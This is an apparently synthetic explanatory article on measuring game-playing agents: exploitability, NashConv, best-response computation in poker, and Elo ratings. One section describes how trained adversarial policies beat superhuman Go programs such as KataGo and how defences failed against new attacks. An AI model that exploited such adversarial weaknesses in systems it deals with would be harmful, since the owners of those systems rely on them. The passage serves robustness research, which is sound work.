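# Exploitability, Elo and win rate as measures of play, and what replaces them outside zero-sum games

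## Games, payoffs and what a score of play should tell us

A measure of play is a number that describes how well an agent, human or machine, does in a game with other agents, and its meaning depends on the kind of game. The familiar measures come from competition. A win rate is the share of matches an agent wins. An Elo rating, best known from chess, is calculated from past results and used to predict future ones. Exploitability is the amount an agent gives up against the opponent best suited to beat it. These measures are fairly clear when two players compete over a fixed total. In many interactions, though, the total isn't fixed. Drivers at a junction, firms in a supply chain or two cooks in one kitchen can all do well or all do badly. Researchers score these cases in other ways, such as by how well an agent does with partners it never trained with, or how much the whole group earns.

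### One small payoff table

Game theory describes a game by its players, the actions open to each, and the payoff each player receives for every combination of actions. Matching pennies is one of the smallest examples. Alice and Bob call heads or tails at the same time. Alice wins if the calls match; otherwise Bob wins. Each cell below gives Alice's payoff first and Bob's second.

| | Bob calls heads | Bob calls tails |
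|---|---|---|
| Alice calls heads | 1, 0 | 0, 1 |
| Alice calls tails | 0, 1 | 1, 0 |

A strategy is a complete rule for choosing actions. Here "call heads" is a whole strategy; in chess a strategy would need a move for every position that could arise. A mixed strategy chooses among actions at random, with set probabilities. A strategy profile is one strategy for each player, and it determines what everyone can expect to earn. If Alice calls heads with probability *p* and Bob with probability *q*, Alice's expected payoff is

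*pq* + (1 − *p*)(1 − *q*),

and Bob's is 1 minus that.

A best response is a strategy that earns its player the most against fixed strategies of the others. Suppose Bob calls heads 60% of the time. Heads then earns Alice 0.6 on average and tails earns her 0.4, so her best response is to call heads every time. But if Alice always calls heads, Bob's best response is tails. Alice's best response to that is tails, Bob's best response to that is heads, and so on. The cycle ends only when both players choose by tossing a fair coin. Each then earns 1/2 on average whatever he or she calls, so neither can gain by changing strategy alone. A strategy profile in which no player can gain this way is called a Nash equilibrium.

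An equilibrium strategy may not earn the most against a particular opponent. Against the Bob who favours heads, an Alice who keeps tossing her coin earns 0.5 on average when she could earn 0.6, but no change in Bob's play can lower that average. Scores of play differ a good deal in whether they reward this kind of safety or success against particular opponents.

### Zero-sum, common-payoff and general-sum games

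In every cell of the table the two payoffs add up to 1, so whatever one player gains the other loses. Game theorists still call this a zero-sum game because the total is constant. Subtracting 1/2 from every payoff would make the total zero without changing how to play, because a player choosing a strategy compares only his or her own payoffs.

In common-payoff games, the opposite extreme from zero-sum games, all players receive the same payoff. For example, suppose two drivers meet on a narrow road and each keeps left or right. If they make the same choice, both get 1; otherwise both get 0. "Both keep left" and "both keep right" are equally good Nash equilibria.

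In a general-sum game, the players' payoffs have no fixed total, so the players can gain or lose together. The standard example is the prisoner's dilemma, which Murphy (2025) presents in *Reinforcement Learning* with prison terms as negative payoffs. Two prisoners, questioned separately, can each stay silent or betray the other. If both stay silent, each serves one year. If both betray, each serves three. If only one betrays, the betrayer goes free and the other serves five. Betrayal is the best response to silence (zero years instead of one) and to betrayal (three years instead of five). Mutual betrayal is therefore the only Nash equilibrium, although both prisoners would prefer mutual silence.

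Common-payoff games are technically a special case of general-sum games. Researchers often use the name "mixed-motive" for games in which interests partly agree and partly clash. *VS-Bench* (2025), a set of tests for AI models that take in both images and text, classifies the card game Hanabi and the kitchen game Overcooked as cooperative, and adaptations of classic social dilemmas as mixed-motive. The boundaries between these categories are not sharp. *Coopetition-Gym v1* (2026), a collection of mixed-motive training environments, lets experimenters adjust the balance between cooperation and competition.

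Adding a third player can also change what "zero-sum" implies. If a bystander to the prisoner's dilemma receives one point for every year the prisoners serve, the three payoffs always add up to zero, yet the prisoners face the same dilemma as before. Hughes, Leibo and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to Resolve Alliance Dilemmas in Many-Player Zero-Sum Games*, tested how often similar dilemmas arise by randomly generating 1,000 symmetric three-player zero-sum games with two actions per player and having one player follow a fixed policy. In 54% of the games, some fixed policy left the other two players in a social dilemma, where they would do better by cooperating but greed or fear gave them a reason not to. This is why the strong results about zero-sum games, such as the minimax theorem, carry the qualifier "two-player".

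### What payoffs measure

Payoffs in game theory are utilities, numbers that express how much a player prefers one outcome to another, with everything the player cares about already counted. They are distinct from quantities such as money, votes and territory. *"Zero Sum" is a misnomer*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, gives the example of theft, which only moves property from one person to another, though the thief's gain in utility need not match the victim's loss. Likewise, two states may dispute a province of fixed size while both prefer almost any border to a war that ruins it, so the game is not constant-sum even though the amount of land is. A player who mistakes such a situation for a zero-sum game will treat the other side as a pure opponent and overlook agreements that would help both.

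The term "constant-sum" needs a small correction because the units of utility are arbitrary. Multiplying all of one player's payoffs by a positive number doesn't change the game. The essay's example is matching pennies with Alice's payoffs multiplied by 100. The two players' payoffs then add up to 100 or 1, depending on who wins, so the sum is no longer constant, but every best response is the same as before. If we plot each outcome as a point, with Alice's payoff on one axis and Bob's on the other, all the points still fall on a straight line that slopes downward. Any two-player game with this property can be made constant-sum by choosing the right units.

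Because the units of payoff are arbitrary, a score that adds up different players' payoffs, such as "together they earned 101", is meaningful only if somebody has first decided how to compare those payoffs. In AI benchmarks the designer makes that decision by writing down the rewards, usually without comment. A claim such as "Alice has no better strategy" does not depend on that decision, because it remains true in any units.

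### Self-play and the table of results

Most modern game-playing agents learn by reinforcement learning, which is trial and error guided by payoff. They need an opponent, and the easiest one to provide is a copy of the agent itself, an arrangement called self-play. In chess, as Murphy explains, a single policy can play both sides if the program swaps the two players' pieces in its description of the board. The learner treats its copy as part of the environment and improves against it, the copy improves too, and the process repeats. AlphaZero, DeepMind's program for chess and Go, reached superhuman strength this way. In games with hidden information, such as poker, and in general-sum games, self-play can instead cycle through strategies without getting stronger, much as Alice and Bob did above, and produce an agent that others can easily exploit.

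Self-play results are also a poor score in competitive games. In a symmetric two-player zero-sum game, any strategy that plays a copy of itself earns exactly half the total on average, however good or bad it is. Researchers therefore play every agent against every other many times and record the average payoffs in a table. The table defines a new game, which Murphy calls a meta-game, where each action is the choice of a whole trained agent. This game has best responses and equilibria, just as matching pennies does.

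Here is a toy version for rock-paper-scissors, where a win scores 1, a loss −1 and a tie 0. One agent always plays rock, one always plays paper, and the third, Mixer, picks each move with equal probability. Each entry is the row agent's average payoff.

| | Rock | Paper | Mixer | Average against the others |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rock | 0 | −1 | 0 | −0.5 |
| Paper | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Mixer | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

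### Three questions for a score

Someone who asks how good an agent is may want to know which of two agents is better, how far an agent is from the best possible play, or whether the answer will hold against opponents or partners the agent has not yet met. The toy table shows how much these three answers can differ.

Paper beats Rock and has the highest average. Win rates and Elo ratings reduce a table like this one to a single number per agent, and on these results both would rank Paper first.

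Ranking the agents by distance from the best possible play gives a different order. Mixer plays the equilibrium strategy of rock-paper-scissors, so no opponent can make it lose on average. Paper loses every round to an opponent who always plays scissors. The table doesn't show this, because no agent in it always plays scissors.

If an agent that always plays scissors joins the group, it beats Paper, loses to Rock and ties with Mixer on average. All four agents' averages over the larger group are then exactly zero. Paper's earlier lead depended entirely on which other agents were in the group.

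Cooperative games raise the same problem with partners. Two drivers who trained together and settled on the left will always score perfectly with each other. If one of them meets a driver from another training run who settled on the right, both get nothing. The best possible play is also harder to define when players' interests are not opposed. In a two-player zero-sum game, optimal play guarantees a definite payoff, the game value, and an evaluator can measure how far an agent falls short of it. In the driving game, the best action depends entirely on the partner. In the prisoner's dilemma, betrayal is always the best response, yet two players who both betray serve three years each when they could have served one.

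### Did easy measurement draw research to zero-sum games?

The choice of measure may also affect which games researchers study. Some researchers in cooperative AI, which studies agents that can find and keep mutually beneficial arrangements, have argued that zero-sum games attracted so much work partly because success in them is easy to measure, though the field's founding document makes a somewhat different case.

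In *Open Problems in Cooperative AI*, Dafoe, Hughes and colleagues (2020) say that machine learning has concentrated on games of pure conflict, and they list its famous successes in backgammon, chess, Go, two-player poker and StarCraft. They tried to measure this concentration by counting citations to earlier multi-agent work, using keywords such as "chess" and "social dilemma" as a rough guide to each paper's topic. Machine learning and reinforcement learning papers directed around 10–15% of those citations to work on conflicting interests, compared with 2% for economics papers and 4% for other multi-agent research.

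Dafoe and colleagues write that tractability "may explain" the attention two-player zero-sum games have received. In these games, the strategy with the best guaranteed payoff is also a Nash equilibrium strategy, and linear programming, a standard optimisation method, finds it efficiently. If there are several equilibria, any equilibrium strategy for one player forms an equilibrium with any equilibrium strategy for the other. Dafoe and colleagues do not give ease of measurement as the reason for the attention. They treat measurement as a task for the future, and want training environments in which cooperative skill can be learned and measured.

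Hughes and colleagues make the argument about measurement in their paper on alliances, which appeared earlier the same year as *Open Problems in Cooperative AI* and shares three authors with it. They write that zero-sum games have long guided AI research because they offer a rich space of strategies and "a clear evaluation metric". General-sum games have no canonical metric, which makes it hard to compare algorithms. *Cooperative Artificial Intelligence* (2022) lists easy benchmarking as only one of several potential reasons for the focus on zero-sum games, along with the drama of a clear winner, the ready supply of ever stronger opponents and simpler analysis.

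None of these works tests the causal claim. The citation counts show that the field leaned towards conflict, but not why. Tractability and measurability are also hard to separate, since a game value gives researchers both something to compute and something to measure against. Performance against a human expert is not as unambiguous a metric as Hughes and colleagues say, because beating an expert shows which of the two is stronger, but not how far the winner is from optimal play or how it would do against other opponents.

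There is better support for the claim that the focus on zero-sum games left a great deal out. Dafoe and colleagues point to a catalogue of the 144 distinct games that arise when two players have two actions each and rank the four outcomes from best to worst. The overwhelming majority of these games contain some common interest. Hughes and colleagues drew payoffs for two-player games at random and found that games close to constant-sum were rare. Iyad Rahwan, who studies cooperation between people and machines, says in MIT Technology Review's *AI Can Beat Us at Poker* that most human interaction is not zero-sum, and that ambitious AI projects had a "blind spot" for it. In May 2026, *Coopetition-Gym v1* still reported that benchmarks covered mixed-motive games less systematically than purely cooperative or purely competitive ones.

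## Exploitability in two-player zero-sum games

Exploitability compares a strategy's worst result with the game value, so it makes sense only if that value is the same whichever player's side we calculate it from. John von Neumann proved in 1928 that this is true of every two-player zero-sum game.

### The minimax theorem

Let *u*(*x*, *y*) be Alice's expected payoff when she plays strategy *x* and Bob plays strategy *y*, where either strategy may be mixed. The game is zero-sum, so Bob does best by minimizing *u*. Let *L*(*x*) be the lowest expected payoff Alice can get with *x*, which occurs when Bob plays a best response. Let *H*(*y*) be the highest expected payoff she can get against *y*, which occurs when she plays a best response.

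If Alice had to announce her strategy before Bob chose, she would pick the *x* with the largest *L*(*x*). If Bob had to announce first, he would pick the *y* with the smallest *H*(*y*). Announcing first can't help, so Alice does at least as well when Bob goes first as when she does. If the players have to choose definite moves, the difference can be large. In rock-paper-scissors, where a win scores 1 and a loss −1, whoever announces a move first loses, so the largest *L* is −1 and the smallest *H* is 1. Von Neumann's minimax theorem states that the gap disappears once the players may randomise and announce only their probabilities:

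max *L*(*x*) = min *H*(*y*) = *v*.

The number *v* is the game value, which is 0 in rock-paper-scissors. In matching pennies it is 1/2 with the earlier payoffs of 1 for a win and 0 for a loss, and it would be 0 if a loss scored −1. Schmid (2021), in *Search in Imperfect Information Games*, quotes von Neumann's later view of the minimax theorem, that "there could be no theory of games on these bases without that theorem".

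By the theorem, Alice has a strategy that earns her at least *v* on average whatever Bob does, and Bob has one that holds her to at most *v*. A pair of strategies is a Nash equilibrium exactly when both strategies have these guarantees. Any pair satisfies *L*(*x*) ≤ *u*(*x*, *y*) ≤ *H*(*y*). At an equilibrium, Bob can't lower Alice's payoff, so *u*(*x*, *y*) = *L*(*x*), and Alice can't raise it, so *u*(*x*, *y*) = *H*(*y*). Since *L*(*x*) is never above *v* and *H*(*y*) is never below it, all three must equal *v*. Conversely, if *L*(*x*) and *H*(*y*) both equal *v*, then so does *u*(*x*, *y*), and neither player can gain by switching alone.

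Whether *x* belongs to an equilibrium therefore depends only on *L*(*x*), not on what Bob plays. So if (*x*, *y*) and (*x*′, *y*′) are equilibria, (*x*, *y*′) and (*x*′, *y*) are too. Unlike the two drivers on the narrow road, Alice doesn't need to know which equilibrium the other player has in mind.

Many games favour whoever moves first or deals, so the value need not be fair. But if the players take each seat equally often, the advantage cancels out, and an optimal player cannot lose on average to anyone. Schmid considers this arguably the most appealing property of optimal play, because a programmer can aim for it without predicting who the opponents will be.

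### From the game value to exploitability

The exploitability of Alice's strategy *x* is *v* − *L*(*x*), the game value minus her payoff when Bob plays a best response. For Bob's strategy *y*, it is *H*(*y*) − *v*, Alice's payoff when she plays a best response minus the game value. Exploitability is never negative, and it is zero exactly when the strategy is optimal.

NashConv starts from a pair of strategies and asks how much each player could gain by switching alone to a best response. Alice could raise her payoff from *u*(*x*, *y*) to *H*(*y*). Bob could push it down to *L*(*x*), and whatever she loses he gains. Adding the two gains,

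NashConv = [*H*(*y*) − *u*(*x*, *y*)] + [*u*(*x*, *y*) − *L*(*x*)] = *H*(*y*) − *L*(*x*).

Adding and subtracting *v* turns the right-hand side into [*v* − *L*(*x*)] + [*H*(*y*) − *v*], the sum of the two exploitabilities. An evaluator can therefore measure the quality of a pair of strategies without knowing the game value, as *Approximate Exploitability* (Timbers, Lockhart et al., 2020) points out. This is useful because finding the value is generally as hard as finding optimal play.

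Take an agent that plays rock half the time and paper and scissors a quarter of the time each. Its opponent can expect the following:

| Opponent's move | Opponent's average winnings per game |
|---|---|
| Rock | (1/2 × 0) − (1/4 × 1) + (1/4 × 1) = 0 |
| Paper | (1/2 × 1) + (1/4 × 0) − (1/4 × 1) = 0.25 |
| Scissors | −(1/2 × 1) + (1/4 × 1) + (1/4 × 0) = −0.25 |

Paper is the best response and wins 0.25 per game. A mixture of moves would earn a weighted average of the three moves' payoffs, so it can't do better than paper alone. The game value is 0, so the agent's exploitability is 0.25. An agent that always plays rock has an exploitability of 1.

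NashConv equals the sum of the two players' exploitabilities, but a player's gain can differ from that player's exploitability. Suppose Alice always plays paper against this agent. She is already playing a best response, so she has nothing to gain. The agent is losing 0.25 per game and could win 1 by switching to scissors, a gain of 1.25, so NashConv is 1.25. But Alice's exploitability is 1, the highest possible in this game, and the agent's is still 0.25.

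Published exploitability figures need some care because researchers define the term differently. Timbers and colleagues divide NashConv by the number of players, as does *StratFormer* (2026), a paper on a poker agent that adapts to its opponents. *No-Regret Strategy Solving in Imperfect-Information Games via Pre-Trained Embedding* (2025) uses "exploitability" for the undivided sum. If two copies of the rock-heavy agent play each other, the first convention gives 0.25 and the second gives 0.5. Units also vary. *Abstraction Agent* (2026), another poker paper, reports exploitability as a fraction of the pot. The term is traditionally used for two-player zero-sum games, but *Projected Exploitability Descent for Nash Equilibrium Computation in Multiplayer Imperfect-Information Games* (2026) applies it to games with more players, where a low figure no longer provides the guarantees above.

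### Computing a best response

To calculate exploitability, an evaluator has to find the best response, which is the opponent strategy that earns the most against the agent. If the agent's strategy is fixed and known, this is much easier than finding an equilibrium. A computer can work backwards through the game tree, a diagram of every way the game could go, starting from the payoffs at the ends of the branches. Where chance or the agent chooses, it averages the values of the possible continuations, weighted by their known probabilities. Where the best responder chooses, it keeps the continuation with the highest value. The value at the root of the tree is the best-response payoff.

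In a game with hidden information, the best responder knows the agent's strategy but can't see its cards. It must therefore choose the same action in all the situations it can't tell apart, which together form an information set. The computer weights each situation by the probability that chance and the agent's play would lead there, then picks the action with the highest weighted average payoff.

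Kuhn poker, a small game often used for testing, illustrates the calculation. The deck has only a jack, a queen and a king. Each player puts in one chip and receives one card, and either player may bet one more chip. Suppose Alice holds the queen and passes, and Bob bets. He always bets with the king, and he bluffs with the jack with probability *b*. If Alice folds, she loses 1 chip. If she calls, she wins 2 against the jack and loses 2 against the king. These two cases have relative weights *b* and 1, so calling earns her (2*b* − 2)/(1 + *b*) on average. This is better than folding when *b* is greater than 1/3, so her best response is to call if Bob bluffs with more than a third of his jacks and fold if he bluffs with fewer. In equilibrium he bluffs with exactly a third of them, and calling and folding give her the same average result.

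The procedure visits each state of the game once, so it is slow for large games. Two-player limit Texas hold'em, the version of poker in which the rules fix the size of each bet, has 9.17 × 10¹⁷ states. At three billion states per second, the procedure would take about ten years.

In *Accelerating Best Response Calculation in Large Extensive Games* (2011), Johanson, Waugh and colleagues cut this to about a day. They reorganised the calculation around what both players can see, the betting and the shared cards. At each such public point, the program handles all of a player's possible hands together (up to 1,326) and looks up the agent's strategy once instead of once per hand. They estimated that this alone made the program about 110 times faster. Sorting the hands by strength made the final comparison of hands 7.7 times faster, and treating equivalent suits as one shrank the public tree by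 a factor of 21.5. They then split what remained into 24,570 independent pieces that could run in parallel on 72 processors. None of these steps is an approximation, so the result is the exact value of the best response, apart from rounding error.

### How exploitable were the best poker programs?

Johanson and colleagues measured exploitability in thousandths of a big blind per game, where the big blind is the larger of the two forced bets that start a hand. A program that always folds loses 750, because it gives up a whole big blind in one seat and half of one in the other. The exploitability is 1,163 for a program that always calls and 3,698 for one that always raises. By a rule of thumb among professionals, a strong player should aim to win at least 50.

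Until then, nobody had measured the worst-case performance of any non-trivial program in the Annual Computer Poker Competition. Researchers had judged progress by tournament results. With the programmers' cooperation, Johanson and colleagues calculated the exploitability of seven entries from 2010. The table lists each program's exploitability and its result against Rockhopper, the top-ranked entry, both in thousandths of a big blind per game.

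| Program | Result against Rockhopper | Exploitability |
|---|---|---|
| Hyperborean.IRO | −3 ± 2 | 135 |
| Hyperborean.TBR | −1 ± 4 | 141 |
| GGValuta | −7 ± 2 | 237 |
| Rockhopper | – | 300 |
| GS6.IRO | −37 ± 6 | 318 |
| PULPO | −9 ± 2 | 399 |
| Littlerock | −77 ± 5 | 422 |

Rockhopper finished first although a perfect opponent could take more than twice as much from it as from Hyperborean.IRO. When the two programs met, Rockhopper came out only very slightly ahead. PULPO was exploitable for 399, more than half as much as a program that folds every hand, yet it lost to Rockhopper by only 9 and won the event scored on total winnings against the other entrants. The other programs were designed to approximate an equilibrium. PULPO was instead designed to do better against weak opponents, and its designers accepted a weaker worst case in return.

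A match result gives a lower bound on exploitability. Littlerock lost 77 to Rockhopper, so a best response to Littlerock must win at least 77. Littlerock's actual exploitability was more than five times that.

The study also found that running the solving algorithm for longer could make an agent more exploitable. Limit hold'em was too large to solve directly, so programmers grouped similar hands together, solved the resulting smaller game, and used its solution in the full game. As the algorithm ran, exploitability kept falling in the smaller game, but in the full game it fell quickly and then slowly rose. Johanson and colleagues compare this to overfitting, where a model keeps improving on its training data while getting worse on new data. An evaluator who had measured exploitability only in the smaller game would have concluded that more computation was always better.

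Experiments in a toy poker game had raised the fear that a finer grouping of hands could make a program more exploitable, but in limit hold'em finer groupings consistently helped. The exploitability of the University of Alberta's own entries fell steadily over four years. Johanson and colleagues thought an opponent was unlikely to win 135 from the best program without already knowing its entire strategy.

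Bowling, Burch and colleagues (2017) describe heads-up limit hold'em as "essentially weakly solved" in *Heads-Up Limit Hold'em Poker Is Solved*, the extended version of their 2015 paper. A weak solution is a strategy that achieves the game value from the start of the game, and "essentially" means that a negligible amount of exploitability remains. The computation also proved that the dealer has a significant advantage, as players had long believed, so the value of a single seat is not zero. It took 68 days on 4,800 processors, and a naive approach would have needed 262 tebibytes of storage (Tammelin, Burch and colleagues, *Solving Heads-up Limit Texas Hold'em*).

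### Exact scores in small games

Researchers still calculate exploitability exactly when the game is small enough. *NashPG* (Yu, Liu and colleagues, 2025), which presents a learning algorithm for zero-sum games with hidden information, reports exact values for games with up to about 27 million information sets, including a version of tic-tac-toe in which the players can't see each other's marks.

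In most recent work the agent is a neural network, so the evaluator must first convert it into a table of probabilities. *NashDreamer* (2026), whose agent learns its own model of the game and trains inside it, describes how. The evaluation program runs the network at every information set of the true game, records its action probabilities, and computes a best response to the resulting table. Using the true game instead of the learned model avoids the problem that Johanson and colleagues found. *Abstraction Agent*, which groups poker hands, also evaluates play in the true game.

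Computing exploitability exactly can reveal weaknesses that a program's designers did not intend. In *Modular Discovery of General Game-Playing Algorithms with Large Language Models*, Li, Schultz and colleagues (2026) had a language model write and improve game-playing programs, then measured the programs' exploitability, which they had never asked the system to reduce. Some of the programs guessed the opponent's hidden cards or dice from the opponent's actions. This raised average exploitability from 0.91 to 1.21 in Leduc poker, a six-card game where random play scores about 2.37, and from 0.47 to 0.57 in Liar's Dice. A program that draws conclusions from its opponent's bets can be deceived, and a best-responding opponent will deceive it whenever doing so improves the opponent's expected result.

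### Lower bounds for larger games

No-limit hold'em, where players choose how much to bet, has around 10¹⁶⁰ decision points, and Go has about 10¹⁷⁰, so no computer can search either game in full. Instead, an evaluator can build an opponent and measure how much it wins against the strategy being evaluated. No opponent can win more than a best response would, so its winnings above the game value are a lower bound on the strategy's exploitability.

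Local best response is one such opponent, designed for poker. It uses the agent's known strategy to work out how likely each hidden hand is, looks a short way ahead, and evaluates the resulting positions as if the agent will only call from then on. Timbers and colleagues report that it could exploit a surprising number of winners of the poker competition. But the method depends on hand-made poker knowledge, and letting it consider more bet sizes sometimes makes it win less, which could never happen with a true best response.

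Timbers and colleagues replaced the hand-made rule with reinforcement learning. Once the agent's strategy is fixed, the agent is part of the environment, so a learner can train against it as on any single-player task. Their learner combines a neural network with a tree search like AlphaZero's. The search can use the agent's strategy but not its hidden cards. In Leduc poker, the exact NashConv of an agent that plays at random is 4.74. The learner found 4.72 when it stored its estimates in a table and 4.07 when it used a neural network.

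They then compared the two methods in two-player Texas hold'em, using simple strategies whose exploitability they could calculate exactly. They measured exploitability in big blinds per game and summed it over both seats, so always folding scores 1.50, twice the 750 thousandths of a big blind from Johanson and colleagues.

| Strategy under test | Exact | Learned best response | Local best response |
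|---|---|---|---|
| Always fold | 1.50 | 1.50 | 1.50 |
| Always call | 2.33 | 1.61 | 2.31 |
| Random | 8.80 | 8.71 | 5.69 |

Local best response does very well against the agent that always calls, because its built-in assumption about the agent is correct in that case. To beat the random player, it would need to plan several steps ahead, which it doesn't do. Neither method is better against every agent. Since both give lower bounds on exploitability, an evaluator who can run both should report the larger figure.

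The bigger problem is that a low result from a learned opponent can come from either a strong agent or a weak search, and the result alone doesn't show which. Timbers and colleagues trained their own version of AlphaZero for chess, then trained a learner to exploit copies saved at different stages. It learned to beat an early copy, but not copies with at least twice as much training. They suspect it failed because it never won a game by chance and so had nothing to learn from, not because the later copies were hard to exploit.

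Speed is another reason to prefer the exact calculation where it is possible. In Leduc poker, an exact best response took 30 microseconds to compute and a learned one took 150 seconds, about five million times as long.

Yu and colleagues follow what has become reasonable practice for large games. For no-limit hold'em, Liar's Dice and Battleship, they trained a best-response agent against each algorithm's final strategy, gave every agent the same training budget, and stated that the results are lower bounds. They also had their own algorithm play 1,024 games against each rival. The two tests ranked the algorithms in broadly the same order, and Yu and colleagues take this as some evidence that the approximate exploitability scores are informative. This evidence is reassuring but limited, since the 2010 poker results show that match results and true exploitability can diverge widely.

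### KataGo and its adversaries

The most striking lower bound on exploitability comes from Go. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2023) trained an opponent specifically to beat KataGo, then the strongest publicly available Go program. They could query KataGo's network but not inspect its weights, and they used about 14% of the computing power used to train KataGo.

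KataGo's strength depends on how much it searches before each move. Wang and colleagues estimate that at 4,096 search steps per move it is much stronger than the best human players, but their adversary won 97.3% of 1,000 games against it at that setting. At ten million steps, which can take over an hour per move, the adversary still won 72% of 50 games. Yet the adversary loses to human amateurs, who have no chance against KataGo. The three form a cycle, which ratings represent poorly.

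An opponent's win rate gives a lower bound on a program's exploitability. If a win counts as 1 and a loss as 0, and the players take each colour equally often, the value of the game is 1/2. An opponent wins 97.3% of its games against KataGo, so KataGo's exploitability is at least 0.473. This is close to the maximum of 0.5, even though KataGo plays at a superhuman level.

Real opponents can exploit this weakness even if they can't query a program's network millions of times. One of the authors, an expert Go player, studied the adversary's games and then, without a computer's help, won more than 90% of games against a top-ranked KataGo program on a public server. The adversary also won 6.1% and 3.5% of its games against two other superhuman programs it had never trained on.

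KataGo's developers responded by adding positions from these games to its training. The original adversary then won as few as 0 of 50 games against the new version. But after Wang and colleagues trained the adversary further against that version, the adversary won 47% of 400 games at 4,096 search steps.

Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested defences more thoroughly. They attacked later versions of KataGo that had received more of this special training. They also put a KataGo network through nine rounds in which an adversary looked for new attacks and the network learned to resist them. Finally, they trained a Go program with a different type of neural network, in case the design of the original was to blame. None of the defences held against newly trained adversaries. Their results for the first two were:

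| Defended program | Search steps per move | New adversary's win rate |
|---|---|---|
| KataGo, December 2023 | 512 | 91% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | 4,096 | 65% |
| KataGo, May 2024 | 65,536 | 56% |
| Network after nine rounds of defence | 512 | 81% |
| Network after nine rounds of defence | 65,536 | 42% |

The rows come from different adversaries, so they don't show exactly how much each defence or each increase in search helped. Some of the defences clearly made attacks harder, and the win rates are lower than the original 97%. But testing a defended program only against the adversary it was trained to resist gives almost no information about its exploitability, because every one of these programs would have looked safe on that test.

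### Where exploitability misleads

A best-responding opponent knows the agent's whole strategy and makes no mistakes, so exploitability doesn't account for how hard the winning plan would be to find. Timbers and colleagues illustrate this with two chess programs. One plays very well but loses to a single clever line of play, and the other resigns every game. A best response beats both every time, so both are maximally exploitable, even though the first is much better at chess. The problem is worst in games like chess and Go, where a single flaw can lose the whole game. In poker, the size of the loss still distinguishes small errors from large ones.

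Timbers and colleagues suggest also measuring how much training a learner needs before it can exploit the agent. Tseng and colleagues make this a criterion for robustness, requiring that a program take a lot of training to beat. This criterion separates the two chess programs, because any opponent can beat the one that resigns. However, it is less stable than exploitability, since a better attack method could make the same agent look weaker.

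Low exploitability also doesn't mean an agent will win much. Mixer, the equilibrium player of rock-paper-scissors, only ties on average with an agent that always plays rock. In *AlphaExploitem*, Murgoci, Spaan and Oren (2026) calculated how much an equilibrium strategy for Kuhn poker wins from various fixed opponents, and how much a best response wins from them. The figures are in chips per hand, averaged over the two seats.

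| Fixed opponent | Equilibrium strategy wins | Best response wins |
|---|---|---|
| Never bets or calls | 0.144 | 1.000 |
| Calls far too often | 0.096 | 0.375 |
| Bluffs with every jack and calls with every queen | 0 | 0.250 |
| Bets and calls only with the king | 0 | 0.250 |

Both zeros arise because an equilibrium player calls with the queen just often enough that an opponent holding the jack does equally well by bluffing or giving up. The opponent therefore loses nothing by always bluffing or never bluffing. Only an opponent who chooses moves that do worse against the equilibrium player loses chips.

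An agent that tries to collect these missed winnings by playing a best response to a predicted strategy can lose heavily if the prediction is wrong. For example, always playing paper loses every round if the opponent turns out to play scissors. *Agents That Certify Their Own Exploits* (2026) builds on the restricted Nash response, a compromise that dates from 2007. The designer solves a modified game in which the opponent must follow the predicted strategy with probability *p* and may otherwise play freely. The solution is an ordinary equilibrium strategy when *p* is 0 and a best response to the prediction when *p* is 1. Values in between give up some of the equilibrium's safety for more profit when the prediction is right.

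Murgoci and colleagues instead trained an agent to adapt to each opponent by studying the hands they had already played. In Kuhn poker, it won about 0.38 chips per hand from the flawed opponents it had trained against, compared with 0.08 for the equilibrium strategy. To check that the agent had not become easy to exploit, they had it play against an equilibrium strategy, and it came close to breaking even in Leduc poker. However, a strategy can break even against the equilibrium and still be exploitable. In the Kuhn table, the opponent who bluffs with every jack also breaks even against the equilibrium, but a best response wins 0.25 chips per hand from it. Measuring how exploitable the agent is would require computing a best response to the agent itself.

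Even defining the best response is harder for an agent that learns from earlier hands. The standard calculation assumes a fixed strategy that the evaluator can write down in advance, but this agent may play the same cards differently an hour later. Its most damaging opponent might lose a few small hands on purpose to set up a large win. Programs that work out their strategy during play raise a similar difficulty, and Schmid's thesis extends the worst-case analysis to them by considering a series of games instead of one.

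## Elo ratings and head-to-head win rates

Measuring exploitability requires access to an agent's strategy, or at least a very large number of games against it. Most evaluators have only a list of who played whom and who won. The simplest summary is each player's win rate, but this means little unless we know who the opponents were. Winning 80% of games against beginners may be a worse record than winning 40% against professionals. Even if everyone plays everyone, averaging the results assumes that all opponents are equally likely, as *Game Theoretic Rating in N-player general-sum games with Equilibria* (2022) points out.

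Arpad Elo designed his rating system for chess around 1960 to correct for the strength of the opposition. It gives each player a number and predicts the result of a game from the difference between the two players' numbers.

### The prediction and the update

Suppose Alice's rating is *D* points higher than Bob's. Elo's formula gives her expected score as

*E* = 1 / (1 + 10^(−*D*/400)),

where a win counts as 1, a draw as 1/2 and a loss as 0. If there are no draws, *E* is her probability of winning. It is 0.5 when the ratings are equal, 0.76 when she is 200 points ahead and 0.91 when she is 400 points ahead. Only the difference matters, so adding 1,000 points to everyone's rating would change no prediction.

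After the game, Alice's rating changes by

*K* × (*S* − *E*),

where *S* is her actual score and *K* is a constant that sets the size of the steps. Let Alice have 1600 points and Bob 1400, with *K* = 20. Her expected score is 0.76. If she wins, she gains 20 × 0.24 = 4.8 points and Bob loses 4.8. If Bob wins, he gains 20 × 0.76 = 15.2 points and Alice loses as many. A draw costs her 5.2.

If Alice wins 76% of their games, her frequent small gains and rarer large losses cancel out on average, since 0.76 × 4.8 and 0.24 × 15.2 are both about 3.65 points. If she wins more often, her rating tends to rise until the predicted win rate matches her actual one.

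A large *K* lets ratings follow a player's improvement quickly, but also makes them fluctuate more with luck. The international chess federation, FIDE (2023), sets *K* at 40 for newcomers, 20 for most other players and 10 for anyone who has reached 2400. FIDE takes expected scores from a printed table that differs slightly from the formula, giving 0.92 instead of 0.91 for a 400-point lead.

### Bradley-Terry and logistic regression

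Elo's formula is a version of an older statistical model. Ernst Zermelo described it in the late 1920s, and Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry rediscovered it in 1952, as *The many routes to the ubiquitous Bradley-Terry model* (2023) recounts. In the Bradley-Terry model every player has a positive strength *w*, and Alice beats Bob with probability

*w*(Alice) / (*w*(Alice) + *w*(Bob)).

Setting *w* equal to 10^(rating/400) turns this into Elo's formula. Alice's 1600 points become a strength of 10,000 and Bob's 1400 become about 3,162, and 10,000/13,162 is again 0.76.

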